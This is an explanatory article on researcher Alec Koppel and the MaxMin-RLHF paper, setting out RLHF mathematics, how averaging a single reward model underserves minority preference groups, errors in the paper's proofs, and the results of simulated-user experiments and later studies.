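# Alec Koppel on aligning language models with diverse human preferences

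## Who is Alec Koppel, and how are language models trained on human preferences?

Alec Koppel is a researcher in reinforcement learning, most recently at JPMorgan AI Research. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Koppel mostly works on its mathematics, studying which objectives an algorithm can provably optimise and how much data it needs to do so. Since 2023 Koppel has also co-written papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. One of them, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), argues that the usual way of training language models on human preferences fails people whose preferences are in the minority.

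Koppel earned two degrees in mathematics and systems science at Washington University in St. Louis, in 2011 and 2012, and a doctorate in electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017. Koppel's doctoral research covered distributed optimisation, in which several machines work on one problem, and online optimisation, in which a program improves its answer as data arrive. Koppel then spent four years at the US Army Research Laboratory and nine months at Amazon, working on supply chains, before joining JPMorgan's Multi-agent Learning and Simulation group in June 2022. According to JPMorgan, the group studies complex economic systems, efficient policy learning and mechanism design (choosing rules so that self-interested parties produce a good outcome).

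The latest dated evidence of that post is *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a March 2025 paper on combining several language models while they write. Koppel is fourth of its ten authors and one of two corresponding authors. The first author, Souradip Chakraborty, did the work during an internship at JPMorgan. Koppel is also fourth of eight authors on *MaxMin-RLHF*, whose first two authors share equal credit. It is hard to tell from these credits which ideas are Koppel's own. ISMP 2024's speaker page, *Alec Koppel*, lists a July 2024 talk at a mathematical programming conference, but its title is about exploration in reinforcement learning. No talk or interview on alignment has come to light, so the joint papers are the only evidence of Koppel's views on it.

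### Earlier work: limits, risk and general utilities

Koppel's earlier papers mostly use Markov decision processes. At each step the program is in some state and picks an action. The action earns a reward and moves the program, partly by chance, to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual goal is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

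There is another way to write the same problem, and much of this work depends on it. For a given policy, let

$$\lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

This is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the program spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Up to the factor $1-\gamma$, the expected sum of rewards is $\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, the reward of each state and action weighted by how often it comes up. An algorithm can therefore search over visit frequencies instead of policies, then compute the policy as $\pi(a\mid s)=\lambda(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')$.

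In constrained reinforcement learning, the program must maximise reward while keeping some expected cost, such as power use, below a threshold. The reward and the cost are both weighted sums of visit frequencies, so this is a linear program, which computers solve well. But an algorithm that learns from samples has some error, which can push the cost over the threshold. Most earlier methods guaranteed only that the cost would exceed the threshold by at most some small $\varepsilon$.

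Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, a paper for the AAAI 2022 conference, remove the leftover violation by tightening the constraints. Each constraint originally requires an expected value to be at least 0, and they require it to be at least $\kappa$, a small positive margin. The algorithm gives each constraint a weight, which rises while the policy falls short of the margin and falls when the policy exceeds it. In every round the algorithm tries one state and action in a simulator, then adjusts the weights and the visit frequencies. At the end it averages over all the rounds. With $T$ rounds the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and they choose $\kappa$ to shrink at the same rate while staying just large enough to cover the error.

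Tightening the constraints by this margin lowers the best achievable reward only slightly. If some policy meets every constraint with a given amount of slack, the reduction is at most $\kappa$ divided by that slack. The number of samples the method needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^2$, whereas for the best earlier method with zero violation it grew like $1/\varepsilon^5$. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 32.

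The "zero violation" guarantee holds only in expectation and only for the final policy. An unlucky training run can still produce a policy that breaks the limit, and a policy that respects the limit on average can exceed it on a given day. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, a simulator that the algorithm can query at any state and action, and the existence of a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The small experiment used a queue that holds at most five customers. Over 200 runs, the constraint values stayed above zero with the margin in place, and the reward was similar to the reward without it.

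Some aims aren't sums of rewards at all. An investor may care about how much returns vary, and a robot in an unknown building may need to look everywhere. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, handle risk by subtracting a penalty that depends on the whole pattern of visits:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,r(s,a) - c\,\rho(\lambda).$$

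Here $\rho$ measures risk and $c$ sets its weight. The penalty can measure time spent in the most dangerous area, or distance from demonstrated behavior. In one example, an agent has several tasks, each with its own reward, and the penalty depends on the agent's worst result.

Their main guarantee is that the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this penalised objective, with a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The guarantee requires a simulator and a risk function that is convex (bowl-shaped, with no misleading local low points) and has bounded slopes. Variance isn't convex in the visit frequencies, so they solve a substitute problem. They prove only that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point of that problem, where small changes bring no further gain but a better solution may exist elsewhere. On a 10-by-10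 grid, the algorithm still achieved lower variance than the ordinary method, with a comparable average return.

General utility learning extends this to any objective that is a concave (dome-shaped) function $F(\lambda)$ of the visit frequencies. In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, a NeurIPS spotlight presentation, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) start from the problem that arises when $F$ is not a plain sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This equation works only if the total can be split into steps.

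Exploration shows why a goal may not split into a fixed reward for each visit. Suppose the goal is to spread visits evenly between two rooms, measured by entropy. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has an entropy of 0.69. One more visit to the second room raises entropy in the first case and lowers it slightly in the second, so no fixed reward per visit can represent the goal.

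They get around this by improving the policy directly, in small steps uphill on $F$. Close to the current policy, $F$ is nearly a weighted sum, so its slopes can serve as rewards until the policy moves and the slopes change. Estimating visit frequencies over a large space is slow, so they find the uphill direction by solving a related optimisation problem on sampled runs. With $n$ runs, the error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the small grid game Frozen Lake, the policy trained for entropy covered the grid significantly better than random movement did.

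They also prove that the uphill steps reach the best policy overall, even though the problem looks as if the steps could get stuck at a policy that is only better than similar ones. After $t$ steps, the shortfall is at most proportional to $1/t$. The proof assumes that the uphill directions are exact and change smoothly as the policy changes, and that the policy's parameters match its visit frequencies one-to-one. A table of action probabilities has such a match if every state has some chance of being the starting state, but a neural network doesn't, because many settings of its weights give the same behaviour.

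*MaxMin-RLHF* fits a separate reward model to each group of people and trains for the group with the lowest score. In the paper's first version, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the lowest group score is a general utility, and say that the earlier analysis can therefore be used to derive convergence results for their algorithm. They don't derive any in that passage, and doing so would take some work, because a language model is a neural network and the lowest of several scores isn't smooth where the lowest-scoring group changes.

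They draw a second link to distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing the option with the best worst case over a set of plausible distributions. If that set contains every weighted mixture of the groups' rewards, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the lowest-scoring group, so the two problems are the same.

### The three steps of RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* is an attempt to repair reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. This makes the language model a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Chakraborty and colleagues use the three-step version of RLHF that Ziegler and colleagues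 set out in 2019.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of general text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summaries. Training raises the probability of the example responses, or equivalently lowers

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the average runs over the examples. The result is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

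In the second step people compare responses. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. To turn the choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward $r$ and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(y_1,x)}}{e^{r(y_1,x)}+e^{r(y_2,x)}}=\sigma\big(r(y_1,x)-r(y_2,x)\big).$$

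The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The reward model is usually another neural network, and developers fit it by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_1,x)-r(y_2,x)\big)\big],$$

where $y_1$ is now the response that the person chose. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it puts the chosen response behind by 1, the comparison adds 1.31. Fitting pushes the rewards towards differences that match how often people choose each response.

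The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, people prefer the first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=7.39/10.11$, or 73.1%. Rewards of 12 and 11, or of −98 and −99, give the same probability. Adding any constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and the constant can differ for every prompt. Developers therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale from comparisons, however many they collect.

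The third step trains the language model to score well on the reward model without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y,x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model. The reward model is only an estimate built from a limited set of comparisons, so without the penalty, training could push the language model towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

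This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y,x)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(y',x)/\beta}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by their total, $Z(x)$, so that they add up to 1. It is the best because, for a single prompt $x$, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

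Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 20% and response B 80%, and the rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B. The trained model writes A more often as $\beta$ gets smaller, from 22% of the time with $\beta=10$ to 40% with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and almost always with $\beta=0.1$.

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Developers instead approach the solution gradually, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The formula is still useful in proofs, and *Collab* applies a version of it to one token at a time.

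Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves this step unchanged too. It multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels, so the trained model is identical. Adding 10 to every reward therefore raises the average reward by 10 without serving anyone better. This is harmless with a single reward model, but a method that compares the scores of two groups, each with its own reward model, must first choose a zero point for each group's rewards.

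## What happens to a minority when one reward is fitted to everyone's preferences?

Fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons averages their preferences, and the average can favour the responses that a minority likes least. Chakraborty and colleagues base *MaxMin-RLHF* on this observation and try to prove that a single reward must serve some group badly. Their first proof contained an error and the corrected one still has gaps, but a much shorter argument gives the exact size of the harm.

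They divide the people who give feedback into groups. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons, and $p_u$ is the probability that its members prefer one response to another. They measure the diversity between two groups by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

$$\text{Diversity}(i,j)=\mathrm{TV}(p_i,p_j).$$

A single comparison has only two outcomes, so here the distance is just $|p_i-p_j|$.

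Suppose people choose between a short answer and a long one. A group making up 20% of the population prefers the short answer with probability 0.9, and the other 80% prefer it with probability 0.3. The diversity is 0.6. A developer who pools the comparisons sees the short answer win with probability

$$0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.3=0.42.$$

The reward model's training data doesn't identify who made each choice, and its loss is lowest when its predictions match the pooled frequencies, $p^*=\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. In the Bradley–Terry model, if 42% of the pooled choices favor the short answer, the long answer's reward is higher by 0.32. A reward model fitted to the smaller group alone would have put the short answer ahead by 2.20.

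Averaging gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, so its result can differ from majority rule. If the smaller group grew to just over a third of the population, the pooled probability of preferring the short answer would pass 50% and the reward would favour that answer, although most people would still lean the other way.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow lead for one answer into a large one. If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the trained model writes the short answer 42% of the time with a KL penalty weight of $\beta=1$, but only 4% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

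### Lemma 1 and its correction

To turn this into a theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\phi(y,x)=\langle\phi,\psi(y,x)\rangle$. Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, with length at most $D$, and $\phi$ is the list of weights. Fitting to the pool gives weights $\phi^*$, and fitting to group $u$ alone gives $\phi_u^*$. The distance between them, $\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|$, is the reward mismatch. The first version of Lemma 1 put a floor under it for every group:

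$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2D}\sum_k \eta(k)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_k).$$

The lemma is false. Suppose three groups of equal size prefer the short answer with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The pool prefers it with probability 0.5, as does the middle group, so that group has no mismatch. But the middle group's average distance from the three groups is $(0.3+0+0.3)/3=0.2$, so by the lemma its mismatch should be at least $0.1/D$. The proof adds up differences in probability without taking absolute values, and so treats a group's distance from the average as equal to its average distance from the groups. The distance from the average can be much smaller, because differences in opposite directions cancel.

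Rui Yang and Han Zhao found the bug, and the revision of 26 December 2024 thanks them for it. The revised lemma covers only one group:

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},\qquad \varepsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\ne u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

Groups $u$ and $j$ are the two whose preferences lie furthest apart, and $u$ is the one further from the remaining groups. The lemma assumes that $u$ is further from $j$ than any other group is, by a margin $\varepsilon > 0$.

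Chakraborty and colleagues define the minority $u$ as the group with the most distant preferences, regardless of size, so it could be the largest group. Size matters only through the factor $1-\eta(u)$, which makes the guaranteed mismatch smaller for a larger group. With only two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between them and either can be $u$. In the short-answer example, the lemma guarantees a mismatch of $0.12/D$ for the 20% and $0.03/D$ for the 80%.

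The new proof compares both group $u$ and the pool with group $j$. Group $u$ lies at distance $\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)$ from $j$, while the pool lies no further from $j$ than the groups do on average. The pool must therefore lie at least $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))$ away from $u$. The result follows because a change in the weights can move a preference probability by at most $4D$ times the size of the change. This last step is valid but looser than necessary, since the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve never exceeds 1/4. Replacing $4D$ with $D/2$ would make the bound eight times as large.

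The proof still has a gap because it assumes that some set of weights reproduces the pooled preferences exactly. This holds for a single pair of responses but can fail for three. Suppose half the population prefers A to B with probability 0.9 and is indifferent between B and C. The other half is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C with probability 0.9. Both halves then prefer A to C with probability 0.9. The pooled probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C. A Bradley–Terry model with the first two probabilities must give 0.84 for the third, so a single reward can only approximate the pooled preferences, and the lemma needs some allowance for the misfit.

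Yang and Zhao later co-wrote *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which gives a different kind of bound. It concerns how well a single Bradley–Terry model predicts individual choices, so the pooled preferences don't need to follow that model. The extra prediction loss is at least $2\rho K$ times the variance of the groups' preference probabilities, where $K$ is the number of groups and $\rho$ is the smallest share. For the short-answer example, the bound is 0.072 and the true extra loss is 0.127.

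As printed, their theorem averages each group's probabilities over random pairs of responses before it compares the groups. If both responses are drawn independently from the same model, every group prefers the first response half the time on average, so the variance is zero. Comparing the groups pair by pair fixes this, and the rest of the proof still works. The extra loss applies to any model that isn't given a person's group, including one with a separate reward fitted to each group.

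The correction came too late for the July 2024 proceedings of ICML, a major machine learning conference, which contain the original, false lemma. Theorem 1, as Chakraborty and colleagues state it there, doesn't follow from its proof either. The last line of the proof contains the squared distance from group $u$ to the nearest group, but the minimum is over all groups, including $u$ itself, so that distance is zero.

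### How large is the alignment gap?

A mismatch in reward weights matters only if it changes what the language model writes. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the score that group $u$ gives to a policy $\pi$, meaning the RLHF objective computed with the group's own reward model. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$, the score of the group's best policy minus the score of the policy actually trained. The proof of the revised Theorem 1 ends with

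$$\text{Align-Gap}\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_\psi}{4L_\pi\beta^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{16D^2}.$$

The symbols $\varepsilon$, $\eta(u)$, $\beta$ and $D$ are as before, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^{\mathsf T}\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a table of the features of every prompt and response. This eigenvalue measures the least that a weight change of a given size can change the rewards, and it is zero if some change in the weights affects no reward. The proof assumes that the policies give every response a probability of at least some $c>0$, and $L_\pi$ is $1/c$.

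Several steps of this proof don't hold. The last step should square the whole reward mismatch, $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))$ as well as $4D$, but it squares only $4D$. In the short-answer example, this gives 0.48 for the 20% instead of 0.23. An earlier step divides by $L_\pi$ instead of $L_\pi^2$, and it uses a curvature of 1 for the objective, although the KL penalty provides only $\beta$.

A more basic mistake is that the proof drops the normalising term, $\log Z$, when it compares the log-probabilities of two policies. Its inequality therefore gives a positive gap even when the two rewards differ only by a constant and the true gap is zero.

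Fixing the slips wouldn't make the bound useful for a language model. $L_\pi$ is at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous. For a given prompt, $\lambda_\psi$ grows at most in proportion to that number, so $\lambda_\psi / L_\pi^2$ is practically zero.

There is a much shorter route. For one prompt, the score of any policy equals $\beta\log Z_u-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$, by the same formula that identifies the best policy in ordinary RLHF. The KL term is zero for the group's best policy. Subtracting the two scores and averaging over prompts gives

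$$F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A group's alignment gap is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the trained policy to that group's best policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this identity as a lemma, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends it to tasks with several steps. The identity doesn't depend on features, eigenvalues or a special definition of a minority. Adding a constant to the group's reward doesn't change the gap either, because the gap is a difference and the constant cancels.

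A group's gap closes only if the trained policy is that group's best policy. So whenever two groups' best policies differ, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of them, however developers train it. This result is more general than Theorem 1. The impossibility comes from giving everyone the same policy, not from using a single reward. If developers fit a separate reward to each group and then train one model, they can change which groups have a gap, but they can't close it for all of them.

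A nonzero gap is also weak grounds for calling alignment impossible, because two groups can rank all responses in the same order and still have different best policies if one holds its preferences more strongly. The size of the gaps and which groups have them matter more. The table gives the gaps for the short-answer example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that writes each answer half the time.

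| How often the model writes the short answer | Gap for the 20% | Gap for the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (best for the 80%) | 1.03 | 0 |
| 42% (one reward fitted to the pool) | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 64% (equal gaps) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% (best for the 20%) | 0 | 0.79 |

No policy brings both gaps below 0.24. Under the pooled reward, the smaller group's gap is more than twenty times the larger group's, and a weaker KL penalty worsens the imbalance. With $\beta=0.1$, the smaller group's gap rises to 2.10 and the larger group's falls to 0.02.

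### The experiments with simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect on reward models with simulated users. They had GPT-4 choose between responses while following one of six instructions, arranged in three opposed pairs:

- **P1:** prefer answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- **P2:** prefer concise answers, or very informative ones that leave out no background.
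- **P3:** prefer friendly, funny answers, or unfriendly ones.

Each instruction defined a group of 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The experiment on P1 varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and fitted one reward model to the mixture. It then measured how often the model gave the higher reward to the response a test user had chosen.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
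|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences worse than chance, so training on it would push the language model towards responses that this group tends to reject. Most of the drop in accuracy comes as soon as the group is outnumbered, with 22 points lost between 1:1 and 2:1 and only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. Those last 7 points may be noise. All the group figures are multiples of 0.004, which suggests about 250 test comparisons per group and a sampling error of about 3 points on each figure.

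A developer could easily miss the problem. The average in the table gives both groups equal weight, but if the test users came in the same 10:1 ratio as the training users, overall accuracy would be 0.689, slightly better than the 0.686 for equal groups.

In a smaller experiment, Koppel and his co-authors trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. After training on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, because the majority hardly cared about length. Given two equally positive reviews, the users as a group would choose the shorter one about 60% of the time, so the fitted reward should lean slightly towards brevity. The two preferences are also compatible, since a review can be both short and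 positive. Presumably the model could gain much more reward by adding praise than by cutting words.

The simulated groups, created by giving GPT-4 an instruction to follow, are also much more uniform than groups of real people. Everyone in a simulated group wants the same thing, and the two groups in each pair want opposite things. This makes the effect easy to see, but it is little help in estimating how large the effect is in practice.

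### Is there evidence from real annotators?

The closest recent evidence is about conflicting criteria rather than conflicting groups of people. Shen and colleagues trained one reward model on a dataset called RPR, in which each comparison has a stated criterion such as humour or scientific rigour, but they left the criterion out of the model's input. The model matched 88% of the choices made for humour and 87% for linguistic creativity, but only 42% for factual accuracy and 33% for scientific rigour.

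No single criterion was rare in the training data, which included 724 comparisons for rigour and 761 for creativity. But the criteria seem to form groups. When Shen and colleagues trained ten reward models together on the same data, several did well on creativity, storytelling and humour and very badly on clarity, rigour and factual accuracy, while others did the reverse. The three more literal criteria had about 2,000 training comparisons between them, against about 3,300 for creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity and humour. A criterion can therefore be fitted poorly without being rare, if it often conflicts with a larger group. The mix of training data also matters a great deal. A single reward model trained on a general collection of 700,000 comparisons agreed with 93% of the choices made for rigour.

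The best data on real people come from PRISM, a public dataset that records who made each choice. In a test in *PEBS* (2026), one reward model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. Disagreement between people could explain many of the errors, but some must come from careless or inconsistent choices, and the figure isn't broken down by group.

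*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a related problem, the use of majority votes to decide whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. With three annotators per post, the study can't distinguish a real difference in values from one person's misreading. It presents the extension to reward models as an untested hypothesis.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the P1 experiment with real annotators, changing a group's share and measuring the effect on its accuracy. One obstacle is a lack of demographic data. PRISM includes detailed demographics, but *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes this as rare in public preference datasets. Another obstacle is deciding what counts as a group. Methods that fit a reward to each group usually rely on stable, coherent groups, but real users' preferences may be more fluid, as *Pairwise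 Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out. Someone who wants a short answer about train times and a long one about a medical diagnosis could be in the majority on one prompt and the minority on the other.

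## Does training for the worst-off group treat people more fairly?

Training for the worst-off group can protect a minority whose preferences would count for little in an average, but the result depends heavily on how developers divide people into groups and where they set the zero point of each group's rewards. In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF served both groups reasonably well, but its advantage over a fair baseline was small enough to be due to chance.

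### The rule and the algorithm

The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Chakraborty and colleagues take the egalitarian rule from the economist Amartya Sen's account of the field. Under this rule, society should maximise the utility of whoever has the least. For a language model, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big(\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(y,x)\big]\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

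where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. The original rule is about individuals and this one is about groups, so it does nothing for a person whose wishes differ from those of the rest of the group.

Developers who know each person's group can simply fit one reward model per group. Usually they don't know, so the algorithm has to find the groups from people's choices. It starts with a chosen number of reward models and repeats two steps:

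1. Assign each user to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that user's choices together.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its current users.

Suppose a user has made three choices. Model 1 gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and model 2 gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.18, so the user joins group 1, even though model 2 gives the last choice a higher probability. The steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data (here, group membership) is missing. A bad starting point can lead to a poor grouping.

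The algorithm then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it computes every group's score under the current policy and uses PPO to improve the policy for the group with the lowest score. Once that group has caught up, another may have the lowest score, and the next round focuses on that group.

A small example shows how this differs from averaging. Group 1 is 80% of the population and group 2 is 20%, and the model can give three responses.

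| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | 80/20 average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without the KL penalty, maximizing the average score leads to A, while MaxMin leads to C. Alternating between A and B would do worse than C, because the lower score could never exceed 0.5.

### MaxMin is one reward with different weights

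*MaxMin-RLHF* presents itself as an escape from single-reward training, but its solution is also the solution to an ordinary single-reward problem. As in distributionally robust optimisation, the lowest of several scores equals their lowest weighted average, so the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_u w_u\,r_u(y,x)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the weights $w_u$ are at least zero and add up to 1. This expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. Under those conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, as Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show for a version with adjusted rewards.

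With the order reversed, the inner problem is ordinary RLHF on the single reward $\sum_u w_u r_u$. Let $w^*$ be the weights that make the best achievable value as low as possible. The MaxMin policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_u w^*_u\,r_u(y,x)\Big).$$

In the example, if the reference model writes all three responses equally often, the worst-case weights are 50/50, so the combined rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. Training on this combined reward gives a model that writes C 58% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta=0.02$.

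A single reward can produce exactly the policy that MaxMin recommends. Ordinary RLHF goes wrong by pooling preferences and weighting each group in proportion to its data. Developers still need the separate reward models to find the weights.

Wang and colleagues use the result to avoid a second round of reinforcement learning. They train one model for each preference, raise each model's probabilities to the power of that preference's weight, multiply them together, and rescale the product. When they tried this on film reviews with Llama 3.2-3B, the weights settled at 0.386 for positive sentiment and 0.614 for brevity.

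### Did it work in the original experiments?

Chakraborty and colleagues first returned to the GPT-2 film-review test, in which ordinary RLHF had neglected the 20% who wanted short reviews. MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short, though these two preferences were compatible. In their own film-review test, Wang and colleagues found that a single pooled reward neglected positive sentiment instead, so which preference is neglected depends on the set-up.

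The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and three opposed pairs of simulated groups, P1 to P3. GPT-4 judged the responses to 50 prompts. In P1, one group wants simple answers and the other wants expert ones. A model trained on a single reward, with the majority outnumbering the minority 10:1, had win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. MaxMin had win rates of 57.5% for the majority and 60.0% for the minority. The abstract reports a gain of over 33% for minority groups, which matches the relative increase from 45.1% to 60.0%.

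That comparison favors MaxMin, because the users whose choices trained its reward models were evenly split between the two groups, while the single reward was trained on unbalanced data. The right baseline is the single reward trained at 1:1, and MaxMin's gains over it range from about 0.8 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 7 points. The difference between two such rates has an error of about 10 points if they are independent, and somewhat less if the same prompts are hard for both models, so even the largest gain could easily be due to chance.

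The experiment also does not test the case that motivated the method, in which MaxMin must learn a minority's reward from a small share of the data.

### Small groups have little data

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, AAAI, 2026) tested that case. MaxMin fits each reward model only to its own group's comparisons, so the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. A group with 1% of the comparisons has roughly ten times the error it would have with all of them. The paper's alternative trains one layer of the reward model on every group's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on top. This helps if the groups' preferences have something in common.

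Two experiments varied the minority's share of the data. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted brevity and a minority that mostly wanted positive sentiment. In the second, a small Qwen model solved school mathematics problems for a majority that mostly wanted short answers and a minority that mostly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave scores of 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

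| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On reviews, MaxMin serves the minority worse as the minority's share of the data falls, while the shared layer loses much less. The mathematics results are less clear. MaxMin does better with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%, which is hard to explain by the amount of data and suggests that training runs differ by more than the reported errors of about 0.003. MaxMin beats the shared layer at 15% and 20%, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own gains less from sharing. The table doesn't include ordinary pooled RLHF, so it doesn't show whether MaxMin was better than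 doing nothing special for the minority.

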